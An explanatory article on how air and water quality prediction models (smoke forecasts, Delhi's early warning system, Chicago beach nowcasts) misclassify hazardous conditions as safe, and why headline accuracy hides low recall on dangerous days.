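# Environmental prediction models that classify hazardous air or water as safe

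## What does it mean for a model to call air or water safe?

Environmental prediction models estimate how polluted air or water is at places and times without measurements. Public agencies use them to forecast smoke, decide whether a beach opens in the morning, map pollution between monitoring stations and list which water pipes contain lead. Most people see the estimate only as a colour on a map, a flag on a beach or an entry in a register, which they read as "safe" or "not safe".

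The verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a prediction that conditions are unsafe when measurements show they are safe, and it may close a beach unnecessarily. A false negative is a prediction that conditions are safe when measurements show they are unsafe, and people then swim in the water or send their children out to play in the smoke. People tend to notice false alarms, but a false negative often goes unnoticed because few people test air that the morning forecast rated good.

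### From the monitor to the message

A forecast of "Good" air for an American city draws on monitoring data and a national model. The main concern in smoke is PM2.5, airborne particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, measured in micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). Nearly 1,500 monitoring sites in the United States collect data on fine particles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Air Quality and Wildland Fire Smoke Forecasting* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sends the readings in real time to NOAA, the federal weather and ocean agency. NOAA runs the model every day and publishes baseline maps, called "guidance", which states use to make their own forecasts for the next one to three days.

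The city's forecaster sees that guidance as a number in an online form. AirNow, the federal service that publishes air quality reports and forecasts, downloads two of NOAA's daily model runs, extracts the value for each zip code in the forecaster's area and displays the highest, according to its *Forecast Model Guidance*. The form offers both NOAA's raw PM2.5 forecast and a "bias-corrected" version, which adjusts for the model's systematic errors. The forecaster can look at both or neither before submitting a forecast. The published forecast therefore depends partly on a person's judgement, and a miss in it does not always come from the model.

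The last step turns a concentration into a colour. EPA's Air Quality Index (AQI) runs from 0 to 500, and EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) gives these ranges for PM2.5:

| Category | Index | PM2.5 (µg/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 |
| Unhealthy for sensitive groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 |
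| Very unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | 225.5 and above |

The public sees the label "Good" when the forecast is 8 µg/m³ and "unhealthy for sensitive groups" when it is 45 µg/m³. The Congressional Research Service notes that the National Weather Service relays Air Quality Alerts once the index reaches 151. A concentration of 45 µg/m³ corresponds to a lower index value, so no alert goes out, and people who wait for one instead of checking the app may well assume the air is safe.

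### Forecasts, nowcasts, maps and inventories

A forecast covers the coming hours or days, and a nearby monitor can show whether it was right by the following night. Other models make classifications that take longer to check.

Beach managers rely on nowcasts. Laboratories count fecal indicator bacteria, such as E. coli and enterococci, as a sign that water carries sewage or animal waste, but the culture takes about a day to grow. A nowcast estimates this morning's bacteria from conditions that someone can measure this morning. Among the tools in EPA's *Models for Predicting Beach Water Quality* are SwimCast, from the health department of Lake County, Illinois, and NowCast, from the US Geological Survey and partners in Ohio. Both use real-time measurements to predict when E. coli will be high enough for an advisory or a swimming ban. (AirNow's "NowCast AQI" is a different thing despite the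 name: AirNow calculates it from hourly monitor readings in nearly 900 areas.)

To map pollution in places without monitors, a model learns how levels at existing monitors relate to roads, land use or satellite images, then estimates a level for each remaining square of the map's grid. Nobody measures most of those squares, so a square wrongly marked clean can stay on the map for years.

Some models help classify the objects in an inventory. A water utility, for example, needs to know which of its service lines, the pipes that connect buildings to the water main, contain lead. Where the records have gaps, a model can estimate the probability of lead from clues such as the age of the house, and the utility may then list the pipe as free of lead. Unlike an error in a weather forecast, an error in this list won't become apparent the next day. It remains until someone digs down to check the pipe,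 and the household drinks from that pipe in the meantime.

### How the models work

A chemical transport model simulates how sources such as chimneys and fires emit pollution, how wind carries it, how it reacts in the air and how it leaves the air. NOAA's current one, AQMv7, went into operation on 14 May 2024. Wang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *PM2.5 assimilation within JEDI for NOAA's regional Air Quality Model (AQMv7)*, describe a configuration almost identical to the operational one. It divides the country into cells 13 km wide, with 65 vertical levels. A weather model moves pollutants between cells, and EPA's chemistry code calculates the reactions in each column of air. Estimates of fire emissions come from satellites, and those of emissions from human activity come from an inventory for 2016. Each run of the operational model starts from the previous run's six-hour forecast rather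 than from monitors' particle readings, so smoke that one run missed can be missing at the start of the next. When Wang and colleagues reran the model for the western fires of September 2020 and added monitor readings every three hours, forecast errors over the following 24 hours fell. *Updates and evaluation of NOAA's online-coupled air quality model version 7 (AQMv7)* reports that the model underpredicts most strongly near and downwind of fires.

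Machine-learning models contain no chemistry. They learn from past records which conditions went with which pollution levels and apply those patterns to today. The simplest relative is ordinary regression. EPA's Virtual Beach software builds a separate equation for each beach, which might look like this:

predicted bacteria = b₀ + b₁ × rainfall + b₂ × wave height + …

The software chooses the weights b₀, b₁ and b₂ that best fit the beach's past samples. More elaborate methods replace the straight-line equation with a flexible one, but they too learn from past data. This limits what they can predict, as Joshua Fu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, explained in 2023 in Route Fifty's *AI can help forecast air quality*. Such a model can learn that pollution peaks near freeways at rush hour, but it generally predicts poorly when smoke blows in from Canada, particularly if its training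 data included nothing similar.

Hybrid models run a physics model and then correct its result with statistics. Djalalova, Delle Monache and Wilczak (2016), in *CMAQ PM2.5 forecast improvements to a Kalman-filter Analog hybrid post-processing scheme*, describe one for an earlier NOAA system. The program searches the archive for the ten past forecasts most like today's, looks up what the monitors measured then and takes a weighted average. It then applies a Kalman filter, a procedure that keeps adjusting an estimate as new observations arrive. If the physics model predicts 20 µg/m³ and the monitors read about 30 on the ten similar occasions, the averaging step moves the forecast to about 30. That average cannot exceed the highest of the ten readings. *Improving NOAA NAQFC PM2.5 Predictions with a Bias Correction Approach* reports that, in tests on four months of 2015, a correction from similar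 past cases substantially improved forecast skill but reduced the variation from day to day.

Fu reports that the hybrid model his own team developed was 66% more accurate than a chemical transport model and 12% more accurate than machine learning alone. But an overall accuracy score doesn't measure how many dangerous days the hybrid missed.

### Where the line between safe and unsafe lies

A predicted concentration can be classified as safe or unsafe only by comparing it with a threshold. The United States has two main health-based limits for PM2.5. EPA (2024) kept the 24-hour limit at 35 µg/m³ and lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³. Regulators judge compliance with both over three years of data, so a single day above 35 is not in itself a violation. Researchers who score daily forecasts still often use 35 as the threshold, and the "unhealthy for sensitive groups" category of the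 Air Quality Index (AQI) starts just above it. The annual limit is a poor test of any one day, although EPA also uses 9.0 as the top of the AQI's "Good" range.

The 2024 revision left the daily limit unchanged, and the current litigation is about the annual one. On 26 June 2026, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit unanimously upheld the annual limit of 9 and rejected the Trump administration's request to vacate it (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). Industry groups asked the Supreme Court on 28 August to review that decision (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which leads the coalition and is joined by 25 states, asks whether EPA may revise a standard ahead of schedule without the "thorough" review in the Clean Air Act, and whether it must then consider costs.

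A second dispute concerns enforcement. In July a federal court in California ordered EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that violate the limit (Earthjustice, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*). EPA is appealing the order (Lotshaw, 2026, *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*). The limit of 9 remains in force during these challenges, but most places still lack an official finding on whether they meet it.

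A common threshold for freshwater beaches is 235 colony-forming units of E. coli per 100 ml of water. A colony-forming unit is a cell or clump of cells that grows into a visible colony in the laboratory. States run their own beach programmes, drawing on EPA's recommendations, so 235 is a widespread trigger for advisories but, unlike the air limits, not a uniform national limit. The same count can lead to a warning at a beach in one state but not in another.

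These limits determine whether conditions were unsafe. The decision threshold, which can differ from the limit, is the predicted value or probability above which the model's user issues a warning. A cautious manager might warn at a predicted 150 units, which would catch more of the days above 235 but also produce more false alarms.

### Counting the errors

With a limit and a decision threshold in place, every day belongs in one of four cells. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix.

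| | Measurement shows unsafe | Measurement shows safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Model says "unsafe"** | Correct warning (true positive, TP) | False alarm (false positive, FP) |
| **Model says "safe"** | False negative (FN) | Correct all-clear (true negative, TN) |

Four measures follow from the counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of truly unsafe days that the model flags. Some authors call it sensitivity.
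- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of truly safe days that the model calls safe.
- False omission rate = FN / (FN + TN), the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong.

A hypothetical record covers 1,000 days, 40 of them unsafe. Model A classifies every day as safe. Model B correctly flags 30 of the 40 unsafe days but also flags 60 safe days as unsafe.

| | Model A (always "safe") | Model B |
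|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / FN / TN | 0 / 0 / 40 / 960 | 30 / 60 / 10 / 900 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 93% |
| Recall | 0% | 75% |
| Specificity | 100% | 93.75% |
| False omission rate | 4% | 1.1% |

Model A has the best accuracy and specificity, but it has never issued a warning. Safe days outnumber unsafe ones by 24 to 1, so they dominate any measure that pools the two. An accuracy of 96% for a rare hazard may therefore mean very little, and a reader should check the recall first.

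The false omission rate gives a swimmer the chance that today's "safe" is wrong, but it also has to be compared with the base rate, the share of unsafe days in the whole record. Model A's false omission rate is 4%, the same as the base rate, so a swimmer who consults it learns nothing more about that day's risk. Model B's rate of 1.1% is a real improvement.

All four cells also depend on treating the measurement as the truth. If the instrument does not detect a hazard, a "safe" verdict can be counted as a correct all-clear even though the hazard is present.

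### What an index leaves out

The AQI covers particles, ozone, carbon monoxide, nitrogen dioxide and sulfur dioxide. It excludes lead, which has its own national air limit. EPA calculates a separate value for each pollutant in the index, and the highest becomes the day's AQI. A day with all five pollutants at 95 is therefore rated "Moderate", the same as a day with one pollutant at 95 and otherwise clean air.

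The Los Angeles fires of January 2025 showed these limits, because the AQI was a bad guide to whether to go outside even though the monitors worked as intended. The Palisades and Eaton fires broke out on 7 January and destroyed about 16,000 structures, burning paint, pipes, vehicles and electronics. On 14 January, with much less smoke in the air, the regional air regulator, South Coast AQMD (2025), reported a good to moderate AQI but told residents to protect themselves from ash. Ash from burned buildings contains toxic substances, and windblown ash particles may be too large for the instruments to detect, so they do not affect the index. The agency advised precautions wherever people could see ash, even when the AQI was green. On 22 January, South Coast AQMD (2025) warned that unhealthful levels of ash were likely the next day south and west of the Palisades burn area, and repeated that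 the AQI would not reflect it.

Lead is a subtler case because the AQI does respond to smoke, but according to the total mass of the particles. *Elevated Atmospheric Lead Levels During the Los Angeles Urban Fires*, by Baliaka, Ward and colleagues, uses hourly readings from a research station in Pico Rivera, about 14 miles south of the Eaton fire. Average lead in PM2.5 rose about 110-fold, from 0.00068 µg/m³ on 2–6 January to 0.077 µg/m³ on 8–11 January, with a peak near 0.5 µg/m³ on 9 January. Even at the peak, lead added only about half a microgram per cubic meter to the particle mass, and the AQI counts that lead the same as an equal mass of anything else in the smoke.

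The episode shows that the lead content of the air can change a hundredfold without directly affecting the index, but it does not prove a false negative. The national limit for lead in particles of all sizes is 0.15 µg/m³, averaged over three months, and four days at 0.077 µg/m³ would raise that average by only about 0.003 µg/m³. Baliaka and colleagues say that the health effects of brief spikes are not well understood. Lead at Pico Rivera had also returned to roughly its earlier level by the evening of 11 January, so the green readings of 14 January did not conceal the spike.

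Information on other metals came later. Scientific American's *Urban Wildfire Smoke Sensors Miss Some Harmful Chemicals* reports that the regulator's network tracked five common pollutants during the fires. The regulator also routinely samples toxic substances in places such as central Los Angeles, but two weeks after the fires began it had not yet analysed and published the samples from the days of burning, according to Axios' *What the air quality index misses* (2025). It then set up extra monitoring around the burn areas for asbestos and for metals including lead, arsenic and selenium. By the time this programme ended on 8 July, it had collected 215 metal samples and 220 asbestos samples and found no levels of concern, even at the height of debris removal, according to South Coast AQMD's *Expanded Air Monitoring for LA Wildfires Concludes*. These samples were taken during the clean-up,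 so they don't show what was in the air while the houses were burning.

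## How often do air quality forecasts miss dangerous days?

In the 2023 fire season, five of six forecasting systems for American cities missed more than 60% of the days with high fine-particle pollution. The sixth correctly predicted 77% of those days, but it also predicted high pollution on about 40% of the other days. Berlinghieri, Burt and colleagues (2024) calculated these rates in *Are Hourly PM2.5 Forecasts Sufficiently Accurate to Plan Your Day?* by scoring each forecast based on how a resident would use it in the morning.

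### Six forecasts and a glance at the monitor

The study covers 30 urban areas from May to October 2023. In each, a hypothetical resident reads the forecast for the next 24 hours and stays indoors if it predicts more than 35 µg/m³ in any hour. The researchers checked that decision against nearby AirNow monitors. Dropping days with missing data left 5,031 area-days (one urban area on one day). Pollution was high on 219 of them, or 4.4%.

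A day counts as high in this study if any single hour exceeds 35 µg/m³, whereas the federal limit of 35 applies to the 24-hour average. Two hours of thick smoke would therefore make a day "high" even if its average was unremarkable. The study measures how well forecasts warn of bad hours, which is harder than predicting violations of the daily limit.

Four of the forecasts simulate the atmosphere. NOAA runs two of them, HRRR-Smoke and the National Air Quality Forecast Capability (NAQFC). NASA runs GEOS-CF, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the global forecast of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS). HAQES is a plain average of five existing forecasts. Aurora, from Microsoft, is the only machine-learning model in the group. It is a "foundation model", meaning Microsoft first trained it on a very large body of weather and climate data and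 then adapted it to air pollution.

The researchers compared all six with a persistence baseline, a forecast that anyone with a phone can make. It assumes that the monitor reading at 11:00 UTC (7 a.m. in New York) will hold for the whole day.

The counts below come from Berlinghieri and colleagues. The accuracy, the false omission rate and the row for a forecast that always predicts "safe" are calculated from those counts.

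| Forecast | TP | FP | FN | TN | Recall | Accuracy | False omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (machine learning) | 25 | 7 | 194 | 4,805 | 11.4% | 96.0% | 3.9% |
| HRRR-Smoke (physics) | 27 | 7 | 192 | 4,805 | 12.3% | 96.0% | 3.8% |
| NAQFC (physics) | 64 | 130 | 155 | 4,682 | 29.2% | 94.3% | 3.2% |
| HAQES (average of five) | 71 | 59 | 148 | 4,753 | 32.4% | 95.9% | 3.0% |
| CAMS (physics) | 79 | 41 | 140 | 4,771 | 36.1% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
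| GEOS-CF (physics) | 169 | 1,892 | 50 | 2,920 | 77.2% | 61.4% | 1.7% |
| Persistence baseline | 69 | 7 | 150 | 4,805 | 31.5% | 96.9% | 3.0% |
| Always "safe" | 0 | 0 | 219 | 4,812 | 0% | 95.6% | 4.4% |

Aurora's accuracy was 96.0%, compared with 95.6% for a forecast that never warns. It correctly predicted 25 of the 219 high-pollution days and missed the other 194. The chance of high pollution was 4.4% across all days, or about one in 23, and 3.9% on days Aurora classified as safe, or about one in 26. Its warnings were much more useful, since 25 of the 32 were correct.

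HRRR-Smoke did barely better, so low recall is not limited to machine learning. One reason is that HRRR-Smoke simulates only the smoke from fires that satellites detect and leaves out particles from traffic and industry, so its totals tend to be too low, especially in places with a lot of other pollution.

The persistence baseline caught 69 high-pollution days with only seven false alarms. CAMS and HAQES caught slightly more, while Aurora, HRRR-Smoke and NAQFC caught fewer. On those 69 days the monitors already read above 35 in the early morning, so the three weaker forecasts must have rated some of those days safe despite the high readings. *Improving air quality forecasts*, from the MIT Center for Sustainability Science and Strategy, describes cases in which the morning reading was already elevated and the forecast showed no high value at any hour of the day. It adds that NOAA is working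 to bring near-real-time monitor readings into its forecasts.

Persistence is still a weak baseline. It missed 150 high-pollution days, all of which began with a reading at or below 35. People most need a forecast on those days, because they can't tell from the monitor that pollution will rise.

GEOS-CF was the only system for which the risk of high pollution on days forecast "safe" was less than half the overall risk (1.7%, compared with 4.4%). But it warned on 41% of all area-days. It gave 1,892 false alarms, about 11 for each correct warning, and had the lowest accuracy of the six systems. Random warnings at the same rate would have caught about 41% of the high-pollution days, so its recall of 77% reflects real skill as well as a tendency to predict high values. Still, few people will stay indoors two days in five from May to October, and those who stop believing the warnings lose the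 benefit of the correct ones.

All these results use 35 µg/m³ both to define a high-pollution day and as the decision threshold. Berlinghieri and colleagues did not test how many more days a lower decision threshold would have caught.

The researchers did test whether the forecasts help people decide when to go out. They assume someone who has to spend an hour outdoors picks the hour with the lowest forecast, and calculate how much worse the air was than in the day's cleanest hour. On high-pollution days, the difference is 19.3 µg/m³ with the persistence baseline, which amounts to picking an hour at random. It falls to 10.5 with CAMS and 10.8 with NAQFC and GEOS-CF, but Aurora, at 18.4, is barely better than random. The test depends only on how a forecast ranks the hours, so halving every value would not change its score. NAQFC missed 155 of the 219 high-pollution days but still ranked the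 cleaner hours roughly correctly, so it missed those days largely because the concentrations it predicted were too low.

### Philadelphia, Chicago and San Francisco

In early June 2023, winds from the north carried smoke from large fires in Quebec across the northeastern United States. On 7 June the sky over Philadelphia turned orange and monitors there recorded more than 300 µg/m³. NAQFC, CAMS, Aurora and HAQES all failed to reproduce the main trends or the scale of the pollution. GEOS-CF came reasonably close on 6 and 7 June but gave a false alarm on 5 June.

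HRRR-Smoke predicted elevated levels for parts of 6 and 7 June, but the predicted peaks were too low and ended too early. A runner who postponed a run until the evening because of the forecast would have gone out in far worse air than it showed. A day like this counts as a hit in the confusion matrix if just one forecast hour passes 35, so some of the hits in the table were forecasts that gave poor guidance about that day's air.

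Later that month Canadian smoke reached Chicago, where levels peaked well above 100 µg/m³ on 27 and 28 June. All six forecasts were substantially too low, though each showed elevated pollution for at least part of the episode, and CAMS got the timing of the two highest peaks right.

In September, smoke from fires in northwestern California and Oregon drifted into the San Francisco Bay Area. A main contributor was the Smith River Complex, which burned more than 94,000 acres several hundred miles to the north. Measured levels peaked near 100 µg/m³ and then hovered around 35 for several days, but none of the six forecasts exceeded 35. The persistence baseline did, because the smoke was already there in the morning. None of the six forecasts would have prompted the air quality alerts that local officials issued on 19 and 20 September.

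### How much the 2023 result can carry

One fire season is a small sample of a hazard that changes from year to year. Of the 219 high-pollution area-days, 182 were in the 21 eastern areas and only 37 in the nine western ones. Aurora predicted one of those 37, and the persistence baseline predicted eight. The western percentages could change considerably in another summer with fires in different places. The eastern figures are more reliable, and CAMS did somewhat better there, predicting 41% of high-pollution days compared with 34% for persistence.

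The method may also have reduced the number of dangerous days the forecasts caught. Berlinghieri and colleagues generally averaged readings from monitors within 10 km of a point in each urban area, but they averaged forecast values within 50 km, or 60 km for CAMS. A narrow plume over the city would look much weaker in the wider average. This can't explain the gap between GEOS-CF and the other systems with a 50 km radius, since their forecasts were all averaged the same way.

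Aurora predicts only every 12 hours, so its forecast for a day has just two values and can miss smoke that arrives and clears between them. Microsoft adapted it to pollution using CAMS data, without readings from ground monitors. CAMS's reconstructions of past pollution can differ considerably from AirNow measurements, particularly when wildfires raise PM2.5, and a model trained to match the reconstructions will learn their errors.

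The more serious handicap is that Aurora receives no direct information about fires. It starts from CAMS maps of the atmosphere, which include any smoke already in the air, and predicts each state from the previous two. Its maps of human emissions are fixed monthly averages, and it has no input for what a fire emits after the forecast begins. Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* that wildfire plumes in Aurora's forecasts fade toward background levels, even though the fire may still be burning.

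Aurora's headline scores did not reflect any of this. According to Hu and colleagues, its developers' evaluation for June to November 2022 found that its error was within 20% of CAMS's on 96% of targets, and that it was as good as CAMS or better on 76%. In the 2023 season, it caught fewer than a third as many high-pollution days as CAMS did. Both results can be true because the few smoky days have little effect on such an average.

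Berlinghieri and colleagues think that developers can remove all three of Aurora's limitations by training on monitor readings, adding satellite data on fires and predicting in shorter steps. Their result is strong evidence against relying on this version of Aurora for smoke warnings. It is weak evidence against machine learning in general, and results from another test support it.

### When the physics models overshoot

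*Evaluating Chemical Transport and Machine Learning Models for Wildfire Smoke PM2.5* (2024) compares daily estimates of smoke particles across the contiguous United States from two chemical transport models, GEOS-Chem and CMAQ, and one machine-learning model. It checks the estimates against EPA monitors and PurpleAir sensors, which are cheap devices that households can install. In 2020, a year of extreme fires in the western United States, the large errors came from the chemical transport models, which overestimated the smoke.

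During extreme smoke episodes in the West, the chemical transport models overestimated concentrations by up to three to five times, while the machine-learning estimates largely agreed with the surface measurements. In the East, where there was much less smoke that year, the chemical transport models matched the measurements modestly better than the machine-learning model did. A calibration that combined both approaches outperformed either alone.

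This comparison does not overturn the one for 2023, because it concerns estimates of past smoke for research on health effects, which are easier to make than Aurora's forecasts of the next 24 hours. The machine-learning model's good record in the West does show that the method can reproduce very high concentrations.

Physics-based models have no fixed tendency to classify hazardous air as safe. The chemistry model CMAQ predicted far too much pollution in the western smoke of 2020, but in 2023 NAQFC, which used CMAQ, predicted only seven of the 37 high-pollution days in the West and raised one false alarm there. Much depends on what modellers assume about the fire. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026), which tests foundation models on California smoke, reports that simulations of the state's 2018 Camp Fire with different assumptions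 about emissions and plume height spanned nearly 1,000 µg/m³. With so wide a range, the same physics can produce a false alarm or a false negative.

The disagreement also affects estimates of how smoke changes mortality. When the researchers combined the 2020 smoke estimates with county death rates, the methods gave consistent results for light smoke but very different ones for heavy smoke.

### Delhi's early warning system

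Delhi's air is usually unhealthy in winter, so a forecast has to separate bad days from worse ones. The city's Air Quality Early Warning System, which dates from 2018, forecasts the air quality index using WRF-Chem, a chemical transport model run on a 400-metre grid, so its errors don't come from machine learning. In *How Well can Delhi Predict Air Quality?*, Ignatious and Rafiuddin (2025) evaluated the system for the Council on Energy, Environment and Water (CEEW), a think tank in New Delhi, by comparing its one-day-ahead forecast with the official index over two winters.

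On India's air quality index, values from 301 to 400 are "very poor" and values above 400 are "severe", a level at which even healthy people may suffer respiratory effects. The last two rows of the table are again calculated from the published counts.

| | Above 300, 2023–24 | Above 300, 2024–25 | Above 400, 2023–24 | Above 400, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days above the threshold | 92 of 139 | 58 of 137 | 15 of 139 | 14 of 137 |
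| Correctly forecast | 83 | 54 | 1 | 5 |
| Missed | 9 | 4 | 14 | 9 |
| False alarms | 12 | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Recall | 90% | 93% | 7% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% | 83% | 91% |
| Accuracy of never warning | 34% | 58% | 89% | 90% |
| False omission rate | 20.5% | 6.1% | 10.9% | 7.0% |

CEEW's *Delhi's air quality early warning system could forecast 'Very Poor and Above'* (2025) reported "over 80 per cent accuracy". The system caught more than 90% of days above 300, so the claim is fair, and even modest, for those days. But they made up two-thirds of the first winter, so a forecast that warned every day would have been right 66% of the time.

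The system did much worse on severe days, predicting one of 15 in the first winter and five of 14 in the second. Its 83% accuracy in 2023–24 was below the 89% that a forecast of "not severe" every day would have achieved. Severe days made up 10.8% of that winter and 10.9% of the days forecast as "not severe", so the forecast gave no useful information about them. In 2024–25, they made up 10.2% of the winter and 7.0% of the days forecast as "not severe". CEEW calls the change in severe-day detection between the two winters a nearly five-fold improvement, but it amounts to four additional days.

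A missed severe day in Delhi is a milder error than a missed smoke day in San Francisco, because the Delhi forecast was often still alarming. The counts imply that in each winter at least five of the missed severe days had a forecast between 301 and 400, so residents were still told to expect very poor air.

The distinction still matters for the city's emergency plan, under which the regional air quality commission restricts traffic and construction in four stages. The commission was supposed to use the forecast to impose the stage for severe air, which bans most construction. But Ignatious and Rafiuddin found that in both winters it waited for measured values before imposing the two strictest stages. Since December 2024, its rules have also required it to impose a stage as soon as the measured index crosses the threshold, whatever the forecast was. This protects the city when a forecast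 misses a dangerous day, but only after people have started breathing the polluted air.

The Delhi system's overall accuracy has been cited more widely than its record of catching severe days. *Evaluation of an advanced air quality forecasting and decision support*, which presents the system, credits it with 83% accuracy for severe episodes up to three days ahead. Ignatious and Rafiuddin also found 83% accuracy in the winter when the system caught one severe day in 15. They cite an analysis by the system's operators that put its recall for severe days at 33% for 2019 to 2024. In August 2026, Rafiuddin and CEEW's chief executive, who sits on the commission, wrote in Hindustan Times that the system is "remarkably accurate". They gave the result for days above 300 but left out the count for severe days.

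Old emission data partly explain the misses. The model used a 2018 emission inventory for Delhi and a 2016 one for the surrounding districts. Its PM2.5 forecasts averaged 163 µg/m³ in the first winter and 149 in the second, about 10% and 15% below the measured averages of 181 and 175. The Week's *Delhi's pollution forecasting system underpredicts PM2.5 by 30-35 pc* (2025) gives a larger figure, but the 35% in the evaluation's tables is the average size of the errors, whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

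Ignatious and Rafiuddin regard the outdated inventories as the main cause of the system's limitations. They did not rerun the model with newer ones, so their study does not show how many severe days it would have caught with an update. Recall for severe days rose between the two winters although Delhi still had no updated inventory, which suggests that other factors also affect recall. Ignatious and Rafiuddin also cite uncertainty about the smoke from farmers burning crop stubble in autumn, the wind, and the depth of the air layer in which pollution mixes.

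Seven other Indian cities run similar systems, which overpredict pollution in some and underpredict it in others. In the winter of 2023–24, the forecast for Mumbai averaged 84 µg/m³ of PM2.5, above the measured average of 52, while the forecast for Pune averaged 52, below the measured average of 68. Delhi's record is therefore not a reliable guide to how the system will perform in another city.

### What is running now

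The NAQFC that missed 155 high-pollution days was version 6, which NOAA replaced with AQMv7 in May 2024. Berlinghieri and colleagues note that the new version's developers report a large improvement. The 29% recall applies only to version 6, so AQMv7's missed days need to be counted separately, especially because it still underpredicts pollution near and downwind of fires.

On 16 October 2026, ECMWF (2026) published the first experimental charts from the newest forecasting system, AIFS-COMPO, which uses machine learning to forecast particles and gases worldwide up to 10 days ahead, compared with five for the physics-based CAMS forecast. ECMWF does not present AIFS-COMPO as a replacement, and the director of CAMS said the operational system "remains the benchmark for accuracy and reliability".

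*AIFS-COMPO* (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026) describes how ECMWF built and tested the model. It was trained on CAMS data for 2003 to 2023 and predicts in three-hour steps, which removes one of Aurora's weaknesses. A five-day forecast takes 50 seconds on a single graphics processor, while the physics model needs about 1,000 seconds on 8,000 conventional processors. The developers tested it on 2024 and compared its output with ground monitors in North America, Europe and China, which they had not done in training. For particulate matter, it had a lower typical error than the physics model in four of six comparisons, with the largest gains in China.

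AIFS-COMPO takes no emissions as input, so it too can pick up a fire only from the smoke already present in its starting maps. Harder and colleagues name emissions as a promising addition. The model's grid cells are about 80 km wide, twice the width of those in the operational forecast. Its training penalised the square of the error, which tends to smooth the maps, and the developers gave particles relatively little weight in that penalty, less than they gave ozone. They suggest that training the model to predict a range of outcomes could help it represent extremes.

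The most encouraging evidence on extremes comes from the 2024 North American fire season, when AIFS-COMPO still reproduced a strong peak in aerosols five days ahead, while the physics model's forecast had clearly degraded at that range. That test used aerosol optical depth, which measures how much light particles block in the column of air above a site. Smoke high overhead raises this measure even if people on the ground breathe no more of it. For PM2.5 at ground level, Harder and colleagues at ECMWF report average errors but not how many high-pollution days the model caught or missed, so their results cannot be compared with the 11% for Aurora or the 36% for CAMS.

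## How often do water quality models miss contaminated water?

In 2015, the model used at Chicago's beaches predicted 14 of the about 200 times that bacteria exceeded the safety limit, counting each beach and each day separately. *Predicting E. coli concentrations using limited qPCR deployments at Chicago beaches* (Lucius, Rose and colleagues, 2018) reports these figures and describes an attempt to improve the predictions. At other sites, the share of unsafe samples that models flag varies widely. A model for one stretch of river in Georgia flagged 82%, and a single method tried on two neighbouring rivers in Iowa flagged 68% on one and 22% on the other.

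### Yesterday's water

A beach manager who samples the water in the morning usually gets the result too late to use it. Culture tests take more than 12 hours, and most of the popular ones need 24, according to *Turbidity and streamflow as real-time indicators of microbial risk for aquatic recreators* (Anderson, Jones and Hruby, 2026). E. coli counts often change by several powers of ten after rain or a sewage discharge, and one day's count is a poor guide to the next day's.

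The persistence baseline is weaker for beaches than it was for smoke, because high counts at Chicago's beaches rarely occur two days in a row. Thick smoke tends to linger, so a morning monitor reading did about as well as most of the forecasts in the 2023 smoke season.

Most nowcasts still start from the previous day's count, because it is the latest one available. They add whatever someone can measure this morning:

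today's bacteria = f(yesterday's bacteria, rain, wind, waves, …)

Lucius and colleagues argue that the choice of equation matters less than the first input. If the causes of yesterday's contamination have gone by this morning, even a more sophisticated equation relies on outdated information.

### Chicago's first model

The Chicago Park District manages 20 beaches along 26 miles of Lake Michigan. Its first water quality model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data. The model combined the previous day's culture results with same-day sensor readings. Buoys at five beaches measured waves and the water's temperature and cloudiness, and weather stations at three measured wind, rain and sunlight. Visitors could read the predictions online.

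Accuracy was 90% in 2015 and 93% in 2016, and specificity was 98% and 99%, but recall was only 7% and 11.9%. Accuracy and specificity look excellent because the great majority of beach-days were safe.

The recall figures are almost entirely for weekdays. Only 3% of the samples between 2006 and 2016 came from weekends, and the Park District took those mainly when earlier readings had been high or it expected crowds. The figures therefore don't measure how well the model would have done on an ordinary summer Saturday. Mondays were also a problem, because there was usually no Sunday result to base a prediction on.

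### Testing some beaches to predict the others

Quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) is faster than a culture because it measures bacterial DNA instead of waiting for living cells to multiply. It gives a count of enterococci within three to four hours, but costs two to five times as much. Lucius and colleagues, some of whom worked for the City of Chicago, asked whether the city could run qPCR at a few beaches and infer the results for the others.

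The idea depends on a pattern in the old records. Extreme highs and lows tend to appear at many Chicago beaches on the same day, and readings at some beaches follow their neighbours' readings more closely than their own from the day before. For those beaches, a high reading at a neighbouring beach this morning is therefore better evidence of today's water quality than their own reading from yesterday.

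The team sorted the beaches into five clusters by location, past exceedances and the length of the longest breakwater. They chose the beach with the most past exceedances in each cluster for testing, and a random forest used the five results to predict the others. A practical benefit is that the beaches most often contaminated are measured directly.

The team left out five beaches that did not fit the model and recommended rapid tests for each. Four of them (63rd Street, Rainbow, Montrose and Ohio) have long breakwaters or similar structures, and longer breakwaters were associated with more exceedances across the city. The fifth, Calumet, had high readings so often that it interfered with the model. The full design thus tests ten beaches and models ten others, and any recall it achieves applies to the modeled beaches, which are easier to predict.

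Lucius and colleagues then chose a decision threshold that produced false alarms on 1.8% of safe beach-days, or about 30 a season. They found no guidelines on how many false alarms are acceptable, so they matched the rate of Chicago's old model in 2015 and 2016.

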